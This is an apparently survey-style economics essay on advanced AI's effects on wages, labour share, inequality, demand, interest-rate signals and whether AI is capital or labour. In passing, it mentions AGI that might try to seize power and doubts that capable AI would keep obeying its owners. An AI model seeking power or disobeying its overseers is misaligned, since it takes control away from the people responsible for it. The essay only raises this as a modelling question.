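| A burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 as capital catches up |

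If some tasks always remain for people, wages keep rising in the long run as long as capital grows faster than machines take over those tasks. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages collapse only if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks every year. That is more than ten times the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past. But the 18% limit is based on a unit of capital yielding half a unit of output a year once nearly everything is automated. At the present world average of just under a quarter of a unit, the limit would be about 5%, not far above the 4.2% a year in the computer industry.

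Limited natural resources make the outlook for workers worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that a resource in fixed supply earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the slowest scenario, because the resource limits how much capital is worth building. Faster technical progress would speed the recovery, because wages rise in step with productivity after full automation. They would return to their old level after about 52 years if productivity grew by 2% a year, or 11 years if it grew by 10%.

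A government could also hold automation back. Korinek and Suh find that doing so from year 14 of the 20-year scenario would keep wages growing exponentially. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would lose almost all of the output it could have had.

Averages hide large differences between workers in all of these cases. Restrepo describes two kinds of transition. When compute is scarce, people move gradually out of the work that AI takes over, and total wages rise smoothly. When compute is plentiful and each new algorithm spreads at once, workers suddenly lose income when AI takes over their last protected task, while those whose task AI still can't do can earn a large premium for a time.

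### Whether people will keep paying for people

Some customers might want a human teacher, singer or nurse even if a machine did the job equally well. Philip Trammell, who wrote the growth survey with Korinek, gives the best version of this argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) before arguing against it. His example is a person whose well-being is

u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

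where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of well-being and human services only 1, so this person doesn't care much about the human touch. But L can't grow, because there is only one worker per person. With L fixed at 1, human services take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then the person has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing. The labour share would rise towards 100%, even though machines could do everything.

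In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that people want experiences they can share with other people, and that plentiful AI art will make human art more valuable. He also points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% do now, and that those who left farming moved into jobs nobody had imagined.

Trammell expects such preferences to slow the fall in the labour share without stopping it. Human services would compete for spending with other things that stay scarce, such as beaches, minerals and patented products, and with goods whose value depends on having more than a rival, such as weapons and advertising. Mining currently makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%.

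Human services also take time to enjoy, so they compete with other uses of that time. As the alternatives improve, people may turn down a play even if it is free. Trammell thinks that rich people who prefer a driverless taxi would refuse a free ride with a human driver. Restrepo makes the related point that an AI therapist who was always available and never tired might make up for the missing human touch by providing more therapy.

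The hardest problem for the optimists is that people keep inventing new products. Trammell's formula caps the well-being from machine-made goods at 10 units, but inventions raise that cap. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. But people invented cars and telephones, and songs still take a tiny share of income. Coca-Cola's original drink has likewise fallen from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20%, although many people love it and the company can make as much of it as it likes.

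I find the Mongolian example more convincing than the soda one. Coca-Cola lost ground to other drinks that do much the same thing, and it isn't obvious that a machine can replace a friend's wedding speech in that way. Trammell himself notes that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which have been far better at it for decades. But very few players make a living from chess. If human services survive mainly as performances by stars, the labour share could stay well above zero while most people earn little.

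Living standards depend less on labour's share of income than on the size of the economy. If that share fell from 66% to 5%, total wages would be back at their original level once output reached about 13 times its original size, and would rise above it with further growth.

### Who owns the machines

When most income comes from capital, the distribution of capital largely determines the distribution of income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) revive the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because a worker can use only so many tools, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

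The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Shares matter most in an automated economy because a cheap house contributes nothing to it. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income in such an economy could reach about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

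Fast growth would also widen the gaps more quickly. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and live on its returns. One saves 90% of that income and the other saves 50%. At a return of 5% a year, the first is 1.8 times as rich as the second after 30 years. At 20%, the first is 8 times as rich. Rich investors may also earn higher returns, since they can buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines and know-how that make their workers more productive.

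Trammell and Patel conclude that a globally coordinated progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He accepts that capital's share may rise, perhaps to 70% or 80%. For it to approach 100%, he argues, new capital must keep earning enough to cover its loss in value plus the 3% to 5% a year that savers want for waiting, however much capital already exists. Fast progress makes this harder, because next year's chips make this year's nearly worthless. If AI equipment lost 30% of its value each year, a unit of capital would have to yield at least a third of a unit of output a year.

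Erdil and Besiroglu's figures give a yield of 0.93 for an artificial worker that costs $30,000, well above that threshold, and 0.30 for one that costs $150,000, just below it. Albrecht's objection is therefore strong if robots stay expensive and much weaker if most work needs only chips. As he says, land or energy could still lower the yield later. But he overstates his case when he writes that labour would be worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it, because the worker in Restrepo's example competes with a perfect substitute and still earns $10,000.

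Albrecht opposes the tax on capital income, arguing that workers would end up paying it. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 50% tax means capital has to earn 8% before tax. Firms would then use less capital, and workers with fewer machines would earn less. Coordination between countries wouldn't help, because people could still avoid the tax by saving less.

This is right as long as production requires both workers and machines. It no longer applies under full automation, because the wage in Korinek and Suh's model then doesn't depend on the amount of capital. The tax would slow growth instead, as Trammell and Patel admit. A government that followed both arguments would wait to impose the tax until wages had stopped depending on investment, but by then the owners might have the political power to prevent it.

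Albrecht cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could still tax consumption or land. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But it would let ownership keep concentrating, and they worry about the power ownership brings as well as the income. A land tax would raise too little, because natural resources earn only about 5% of income.

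Thompson doubts that any of this would matter to people who already had everything they wanted, but that assumes machines able to supply everyone would do so. People without shares or well-paid work would depend on their remaining wages, tax-funded support or gifts from owners. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI that can do anything but still obeys its owners and the property laws of 2025. This doubt is fair, and no model in this debate addresses it.

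### Who buys the output

Firms may lose customers if machines replace workers' incomes with income for owners. Imas illustrates this worry in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. When nets that need no workers take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconuts and everyone may be better off. Then machines take over the coconuts too. The workers now earn nothing, and each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts, so the machines produce 200 units even though they could produce 10,000.

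The parable leaves out that the workers could supply each other, as in Restrepo's zone without AGI, because they still know how to fish and climb trees. Output would fall to 200 only if the owners kept the workers away from the sea and the trees. The parable therefore works better as an argument about who controls land than as one about a shortage of demand.

Imas also builds a model in which spending determines output. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. With a labour share of 60%, people on average spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also spend 38 a year regardless of income, so

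output = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. On average, people now spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar of income. Cheaper goods raise the fixed part of spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls by nearly half, to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

Fixed spending would have to double, to 76.5, to prevent any fall. The model is also very sensitive to small changes. With fixed spending at 40, output shrinks whenever the labour share drops below 57%. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that labour's share of US income has fallen markedly since the 1980s. The economy has kept growing over that period, so something else has made up the difference.

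Investment is the most obvious replacement for lost consumer spending, since owners can use the income they don't spend to build more machines. In a version of the model where investment starts at 15% of output, it would have to rise to more than 50% to keep output at 100. Imas considers that unrealistic without a large increase in the number of profitable projects. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37.

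Saving more than 50% of income is a lot, though some East Asian countries have saved 40%. The bigger problem for the demand objection is that full automation should make investment more profitable. In Korinek and Suh's model, the yearly earnings of a unit of capital rise from 0.14 to 0.5, so interest rates would be far above any floor. If machines can build more machines, the economy can use almost any amount of saving, at least until land or energy runs short.

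But investment makes sense only if somebody eventually wants what it produces, so owners who had enough of everything would have no reason to build more machines. Imas doubts they would reach that point, because people have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning, foreign travel and cosmetic surgery. Trammell adds longer lives, philanthropy and military competition, none of which has an obvious limit. Owners' demand could therefore probably keep the economy growing, though that growth would do little for anyone else.

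Automation can also shrink an economy by reducing saving. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement and those savings pay for the economy's capital. Programmers write code that lasts, and old code eventually competes with new programmers. Wages fall, so the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started, with capital down 65% and wages down 25%. With a higher saving rate, people are permanently better off.

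The two mechanisms call for opposite remedies, more spending in the first case and more saving in the second. Imas suggests that a public investment fund could help with both by giving every citizen a share of capital income. Alaska already pays its residents dividends from such a fund. Imas would not allow people to sell their shares, because those who did could end up with neither wages nor capital. His answer to the question in his title is "probably not", because the economy would shrink only if nearly all work disappeared and governments did nothing.

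### What the output is for

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, thinks most forecasts neglect demand in a more basic way. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, December 2026), she argues that almost all economic studies of AI focus on how much more it will let people produce, and few address what the extra output will be for. In her view, economic value comes from meeting human needs, so a problem stops driving growth once technology has solved it.

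Coyle's main example is light. In the middle of the nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of UK GDP, and printing, which put the monks who copied books out of work, is 0.5%. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink similarly if it becomes cheap and abundant, and she predicts that value will move to human relationships, trust and handmade goods.

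The first half of this argument is Baumol's cost disease, which many supply-side models already include through a low elasticity of substitution. Coyle's criticism applies better to models that treat output as a single good, because they can't represent people losing interest in what AI makes. Her examples are also selective. Oil was once mainly a lamp fuel, and as Trammell points out, its share of GDP rose while production grew a thousandfold, because people found new uses for it in cars, aircraft and plastics. AI will probably have more uses than either oil or electric light, and it can help invent them.

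If Coyle is right about where spending will go, GDP could grow much more slowly than the output of machine-made goods. Cunningham argues that a taste for human services would change who earns the income but wouldn't stop the output of everything else from doubling every year. That is true of quantities, but GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending. If machine-made goods were 10% of spending and their output doubled in a year while human services stayed the same, GDP would grow by about 7%. At 3% of spending, GDP would grow by about 2%, roughly as fast as US output per person has grown over the past 150 years.

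## Whether equilibrium models hold when change is fast

Growth models can predict GDP after spending has shifted towards human services, but most skip the years in which people change jobs and firms build the machines. They describe an economy in equilibrium, and critics object that AI could change things too fast for any equilibrium to last. "Equilibrium" covers several assumptions, and rapid change is a bigger problem for some than for others. It matters which assumptions fail because, as the online essay *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* argues, the mathematics in economists' papers is usually right, but their claims about reality depend on the assumptions.

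### Four meanings of equilibrium

Market clearing means that prices adjust until buyers want exactly what sellers offer. This condition doesn't limit how much the economy changes from one moment to the next, so it can hold even when growth is very fast. But prices then have to move quickly. The long wait for some gas turbines suggests that their prices haven't risen enough to match orders to production. Market clearing is least realistic for labour, because employers rarely cut pay.

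Many models also assume that the economy is near its long-run path, where capital has adjusted and workers have moved to the jobs where they are needed. An economy can be far from that path even if every market clears. If a new mine doubles the demand for housing in a small town, rents can balance supply and demand within weeks, but builders may need years to bring rents back down. Rapid automation would keep the whole economy far from its long-run path in the same way, so this assumption is the least likely to hold.

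Foresight is the assumption that people know what is coming, or at least the probabilities. The planner in the default version of Epoch's GATE model has complete foresight, but people disagree widely about AI's effects. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, about 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it, and 49% expected it to at least halve the time. Professional investors may be better informed, and interest rates can be used to check what they expect.

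Equilibrium models use numbers estimated from past data, and these estimates are reliable only for changes similar to those in the data. There is some evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks stays low even under extreme changes, since computing became vastly cheaper without taking a growing share of income. Estimates of how quickly office workers find jobs in other fields are less reliable, because they come from periods when far fewer office workers were looking for work at once.

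### Supply and demand for AI labour

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that AGI would bring two well-supported economic principles into conflict. He defines AGI as chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that together can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills.

Two economic principles have opposite implications for the price of AI labour, which is both labour and a manufactured good. The first is that there is no fixed "lump of labour". When a population grows, people find new productive things to do, so labour keeps its value in the long run. This implies that the price of AI labour will stay high. The second is that when demand for a manufactured good grows, manufacturers expand and learn to make it more efficiently, so it becomes cheaper in the long run.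 This implies that the price of AI labour will be low.

Byrnes thinks both processes would continue without end. While AI labour was expensive, manufacturers would profit by making more of it, and while it was cheap, people would profit by finding new uses for it. On a supply-and-demand diagram, both curves would keep moving to the right without settling, and the price would depend on which moved faster. The market for socks, he says, would settle after a change in demand. If demand quadrupled overnight, the price would jump, manufacturers would expand over the following weeks or months, and the price would return to roughly its old level. He concludes that anyone who accepts both principles should expect the world economy to grow by far more than 100% a year, although most economists consider such growth absurd.

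But supply can equal demand at every moment while both curves move. Suppose that at a price p, buyers want D/p units of AI labour and manufacturers offer S·p units. The market clears when these are equal, so

p = √(D/S) and (quantity sold) = √(D·S)

The table starts with D and S both at 1.

| Demand (D) each year | Supply (S) each year | Price after five years | Quantity after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
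| Doubles | Doubles | 1 | 32 |
| Doubles | Quadruples | 0.18 | 181 |
| Quadruples | Doubles | 5.7 | 181 |

The market clears throughout in all three cases. When a reader raised a similar point, Byrnes replied that by "reaching equilibrium" he meant a process settling down, not a price matching immediate supply and demand. He is therefore disputing the assumption of a stable long-run position.

Growth models can also work without a resting point. In the A·K model, demand for machines keeps up with supply, and growth never has to settle down. Byrnes's argument is useful against people who let either the supply curve or the demand curve move but treat the other as fixed. Doing so leads some to conclude that AI labour must stay valuable and others that it must become almost worthless.

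Byrnes's argument doesn't show how fast the curves would move. He guesses that the computing and electricity for an AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour. At that price, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives growth well above 100% a year if most work needs only a computer, but only about 5% if each artificial worker also needs a $100,000 robot. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends mainly on how quickly companies could make robots cheap, and his two principles don't determine that.

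### A model with slow wages and job searches

The working paper by Korinek and colleagues presents three scenarios for 2030. It is a good test of how much the equilibrium assumptions matter because it relaxes some of them. The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, belongs to Anthropic, a company with a commercial interest in how people see AI's effects. Some of the inputs also come from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. But the equations are public, and an online tool lets anyone change the main inputs.

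This version of the task model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of workers. The rest work in jobs such as construction, cleaning and transport, which AI doesn't affect directly. The table gives the assumptions for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
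| Share of that work where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI: 4%, 12% or 30%. Korinek and colleagues estimate this share at 1.4% for mid-2026. To reach 30% by the start of 2030, the share would have to double about every nine or ten months.

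Automating a task can affect productivity and workers very differently. Suppose AI does work for $95 that used to cost $100 in wages. The economy saves only $5, but workers lose the whole $100. Large savings make it easier for workers to gain elsewhere, because they leave more to spend on the work people still do.

Automated tasks need capital, which takes time to build. In the main version of the model, a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3%. When capital is scarce, its owners receive more of the gains from AI and workers receive less.

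Wages in cognitive occupations also adjust slowly in the model. Each year, they close half of the gap to the level at which everyone who wanted a cognitive job could have one. Until they reach that level, employers lay people off. Korinek and colleagues chose this speed as a compromise between base pay, which employers usually change about once a year and rarely cut, and pay for new hires, which follows productivity closely.

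People who lose their jobs then have to search for new ones. In normal times, about 0.9% of workers leave a job each month and need a little over four months to find another, so just under 4% of the labour force is unemployed. If the search took twice as long, unemployment would nearly double even if the rate of job loss stayed the same. Changing fields is especially hard, and only about one in seven people who find a job moves between the two groups. In the modest scenario, an unemployed cognitive worker's search in the other group is 17% as effective as a search in their own, a figure based on past data. It is 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one.

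These lower figures are assumptions, but there are reasons for them. Among unemployed people who find work, only about 10% of managers and professionals take jobs outside the cognitive group, compared with 28% of sales and office workers. Finding work would presumably be even harder if a large part of the group were searching at once.

The results for 2030 are:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
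|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

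In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, because workers receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60 of GDP without AI). Nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. The total pay of cognitive occupations falls by 31%, and that of other occupations rises by nearly the same amount of money. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income. They add that no government has responded on that scale to technological change.

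### How much the equilibrium assumptions matter

Korinek and colleagues repeated the extreme scenario with wages that adjust faster or slower, which tests the assumption that labour markets clear.

| Share of the wage gap left after a year | GDP | Cognitive wages | Unemployment, cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +37% | −42% | 2.6% |
| 50% (main version) | +32% | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| 90% | +29% | +2.8% | 24.0% |

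If wages adjust at once, almost nobody is unemployed, but cognitive workers earn 42% less than they would have without AI. If wages barely adjust, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are out of work, but those who keep their jobs lose no pay. GDP differs much less between the two cases. A growth model that assumes everyone has a job could therefore predict output in 2030 fairly well but predict what happens to workers very poorly.

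The assumption that capital has fully adjusted has a larger effect on GDP, and whether the average wage rises or falls can depend on it. This table is also for the extreme scenario.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | 41% |
| 3% (main version) | +32% | +10% | 45% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | 47% |
| Unlimited, as in the long run | +43% | +30% | 49% |

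Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their main version allows more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They think this is reasonable because investors around the world pay for computing equipment, and companies can build it in a year or two. In that version, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Since the model starts with capital worth 3.5 years of GDP, the extra capital is worth almost two years of GDP. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would take roughly half of the country's output over that period, on top of ordinary investment. In late 2026, spending on US data centres was less than 3% of GDP.

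Foreign savers could pay for some of this, but the first row of the table looks closer to what an economy could build so quickly, and even that would take a third more capital. The average wage gain of 10% in the extreme scenario is therefore probably too optimistic. Workers could also do badly with less powerful AI. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with scarce capital and the extreme scenario's disruption to jobs. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain in GDP.

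### What the scenarios leave out

The model does not include the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and so cause more layoffs. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would be 11.9%, higher than its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and nearly all the extra income would go to owners, who may spend less of it than workers would. Unless government spending or lower interest rates made up for the lost spending, unemployment would probably be higher than the model predicts.

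The model also assumes that chips, like buildings and machines, wear out at 5% a year, although chips need replacing much faster. Equipment that wears out quickly has to earn back its cost sooner, so a smaller stock of capital would generate the same income, but owners would have to keep spending heavily to maintain it.

The model also leaves out robots, which is one reason the scenarios stop at 2030. Wages outside cognitive occupations rise 33.6% because workers whom AI can't replace are scarce, so this result depends on leaving robots out. Better robots would reduce the gain and leave displaced office workers with fewer jobs to move into. The model assumes that these workers immediately earn the full wage of their new occupation. In past data, displaced workers who found new jobs typically lost 10% to 20% of their pay.

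The model also omits financial crises, which could matter most if AI disappoints. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match this investment. In the modest scenario, AI raises the income of all US capital in 2030 by only about 1.2% of GDP, about half the annual rate at which companies were already spending on data centres in late 2026. This scenario could therefore include a crash, even though it looks the calmest for workers.

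### The interest-rate test

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a way to find out whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If enough people think this way, lenders can charge higher interest. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use as their starting point:

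r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, ρ is impatience, and σ measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. Even with σ at 2, growth of 30% would give a rate of 16%.

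Expecting AI to kill everyone would have a similar effect, because people would have no reason to save for a future they didn't expect to see. High rates could therefore be a sign that investors expected transformative AI, but they wouldn't show whether investors expected it to go well.

The Anthropic Institute's model does not yet link the return on capital to growth, as the rule does. If consumption grew by 15% a year, the rule would give a real rate of 16% with a σ of 1. In the model's extreme scenario, the return on capital after wear and tear rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. Korinek and colleagues plan to add the link, which they say could raise the return substantially. When capital is more expensive in their model, there is less of it and wages are lower.

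Foresight can also change how fast an economy grows. If an artificial worker costs $115,000 and people save a quarter of their income, Erdil and Besiroglu's figures give growth of about 4% a year. If everyone foresaw the returns perfectly and followed the Ramsey rule with a σ of 1, they would save 97% of their income, and growth would be 30%. Nobody would save that much, but the example helps explain why the planner in GATE invests so heavily.

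### How much low rates can rule out

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues proposed the test, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly mistaken.

Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is nearly certain, but much weaker evidence that they think it is very unlikely. Suppose growth will either stay at 1% a year or jump to 30% after 20 years. The table applies the Ramsey rule's assumptions, with ρ at 1% and σ at 1, to a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years.

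| Chance that growth jumps | Real interest rate on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

If growth jumps, people will be so rich when a 30-year bond pays out that the money will be worth almost nothing to them. A 10% chance of such a jump therefore lowers the bond's price by about 10%, which adds only a third of a percentage point to its annual interest rate.

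Other influences could easily hide a change of that size. Central banks can move real rates for years. Government borrowing, population growth and savers' worries about their incomes also affect real rates. Even yields on inflation-linked bonds, the most direct measure of real rates, partly reflect investors' uncertainty about future rates and how easily they can sell the bonds.

Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that real interest rates are higher when people expect faster growth. But those forecasts cover ordinary differences in growth, so applying the results to growth of 30% assumes that savers would behave the same way in conditions nobody has experienced.

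The link between expected growth and interest rates also has theoretical exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If growth brings desirable new products as well as more of the old ones, people may expect extra money to remain valuable to them, so they would have less reason to stop saving. Chow and colleagues accept that in that case, good outcomes from AI might not raise rates at all.

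### Why yields fall when AI companies release new models

Changes in interest rates may be more informative than their level, because many other influences on rates don't change on the day an AI company releases a model. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around major releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Under the simplest version of the theory, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes from AI, good or bad, were less likely.

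A larger study, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), makes that reading harder to accept. It examined 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and again found that yields fell. The declines were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast. If investors expected faster AI progress to raise growth, and higher growth to raise interest rates, yields should have risen. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether the falling yields mean that investors have become less optimistic about growth.

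One possible explanation is that AI makes people want safer savings. A paper by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which households differ. In its main calibrations, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

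Adding uncertainty to the Ramsey rule shows how such a result is possible:

r = ρ + g/σ − (variance of growth)/(2σ²)

With growth of 11%, ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the interest rate would be 12% without uncertainty. For it to fall to zero, the standard deviation of annual consumption growth would have to be about 49%. That is implausibly large for a whole country, but less so for a household that might lose its wages and owns few shares. Andrews and Farboodi concluded in 2025 that changes in uncertainty didn't explain the fall in yields, but they treated the country as a single household, so they couldn't account for the fear of losing one's job.

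If Maresca is right, investors could expect AGI even when yields are low or falling, which makes the interest-rate test much weaker. Wachter and Wachter avoid this problem by inferring expectations from technology firms' investment instead of bond yields. In their model, rare productivity booms justify the spending, and the authors set the size of the boom to match the investment projected through 2027. But this approach measures what a few firms hope to earn, and those firms could earn it by taking business from others even if the whole economy grew only a little faster.

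## Proposals to treat AI as neither capital nor labour

Companies build and own AI like capital, but it does work that people do for wages, and it might eventually make managers' decisions too. Some economists and AI researchers have therefore proposed dividing the economy into categories other than capital and labour.

### What the two words take for granted

Byrnes argues that "labour" and "capital" mark a superficial difference, between flesh and blood and everything else, and that economists attach different intuitions to each word. They picture capital as something like an injection-moulding machine, which makes workers more productive and has no plans of its own. AGI as he defines it could found a company, learn a new trade or try to seize power, but an economist who thinks of it as capital may never consider whether it would do these things.

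The online essay *Post-AGI Economics as if Nothing Ever Happens* describes other ways AI differs from capital and labour. A tractor makes few decisions and can't learn a new task, while people can do both but can't quickly be doubled in number. AI might decide and learn as people do and multiply as machines do. The essay also notes that the line between capital and labour was already ambiguous in slave economies, where some people owned the people who did the work.

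*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) argues for the ordinary classification of AGI as capital, because firms own it and decide how to use it, it needs maintenance and loses value over time, and it receives no wage. This classification is a good guide to who receives the income from AI under present law, though a different law could change who owns it. It is not a guide to how AI would behave.

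Some readers of Byrnes's argument replied that economics already has a concept between capital and labour, called human capital. It means the skills people acquire through education and training, so economists treat part of a wage as the return on an investment. But nobody can copy a surgeon's skills into a thousand other people overnight, and the surgeon can't be sold, so the concept covers only part of what is unusual about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks AI is partly an increase in the labour supply, partly an increase in capital and partly an increase in total factor productivity (TFP), and that none of these describes it well alone.

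Another reader thought the real disagreement was about what AI will be able to do. Byrnes objects to economists who treat AGI as inconceivable because nothing like it has happened in any economy they have studied. He doesn't object to those who say AGI would be radical but don't expect it soon.

A new label doesn't change a model's predictions by itself. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes output in an economy with AGI as

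Y = A · F(K, L + M)

where M is the stock of machines that can replace workers perfectly. He expects the distinction between K and M to blur, and output is the same whatever anyone calls M. The label does affect the statistics. Suppose workers and the machines that can replace them earn two thirds of all income, and the machines do nine tenths of that work. The labour share is 67% if it includes the machines' earnings and 6.7% if it doesn't, but the machines' owners receive the money either way. To matter, a new category has to change how inputs combine, who makes decisions or whose interests count.

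### Hardware and software

Jakub Growiec, an economist at SGH Warsaw School of Economics, has changed how the inputs combine. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, sort inputs by what they do. Hardware performs physical actions, and includes muscles, machines and chips. Software supplies the instructions, and includes human thought as well as computer programs. All production needs both, just as a meal needs a recipe and somebody or something to cook it. Their production function is

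Y = F(X, S)

X = ζN + K

S = A · (hN + ψχK)

X is hardware and S is software. N is the number of workers, each of whom supplies an amount ζ of physical work and has cognitive skill h. K is physical capital, χ is the share of K that is compute, and ψ is the quality of the programs running on that compute. A is technological knowledge, which people and programs both use. K appears twice because a computer is a physical object that also runs software. People and machines can replace each other within X and within S, but hardware and software are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution below one.

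The function reduces to the usual model of capital and labour, F(K, AhN), when machines do all the physical work (ζ = 0) and people do all the thinking (χ = 0). This was a reasonable description of the industrial economy, in which engines replaced muscles and made human thought scarcer and better paid. People who lost physical work could move into cognitive work, but that doesn't show what happens when machines do the cognitive work too. Growiec and colleagues therefore call it "false comfort" to expect new jobs because the Industrial Revolution created them.

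The table shows how the framework changes predictions about pay. Hardware and software start at 1 with equal weights, and AI then multiplies software by ten while hardware stays the same. The second elasticity is the one Growiec and colleagues use for the United States.

| After a tenfold rise in software | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, as a multiple of its starting level | 1.8 | 2.8 |
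| Pay for cognitive work, as a multiple | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Pay for physical work, as a multiple | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Software's share of income (50% at the start) | 9% | 39% |

When capital and labour are poor substitutes, adding machines makes workers relatively scarce and raises wages in general. In this model, cheap AI raises pay only for physical work, because AI competes directly with cognitive workers. The gain lasts until companies build more machines. If hardware also increases tenfold, output is ten times its starting level and pay for both kinds of work returns to its starting level. Growiec and colleagues likewise expect constant wages alongside rapid growth if AI can replace people perfectly.

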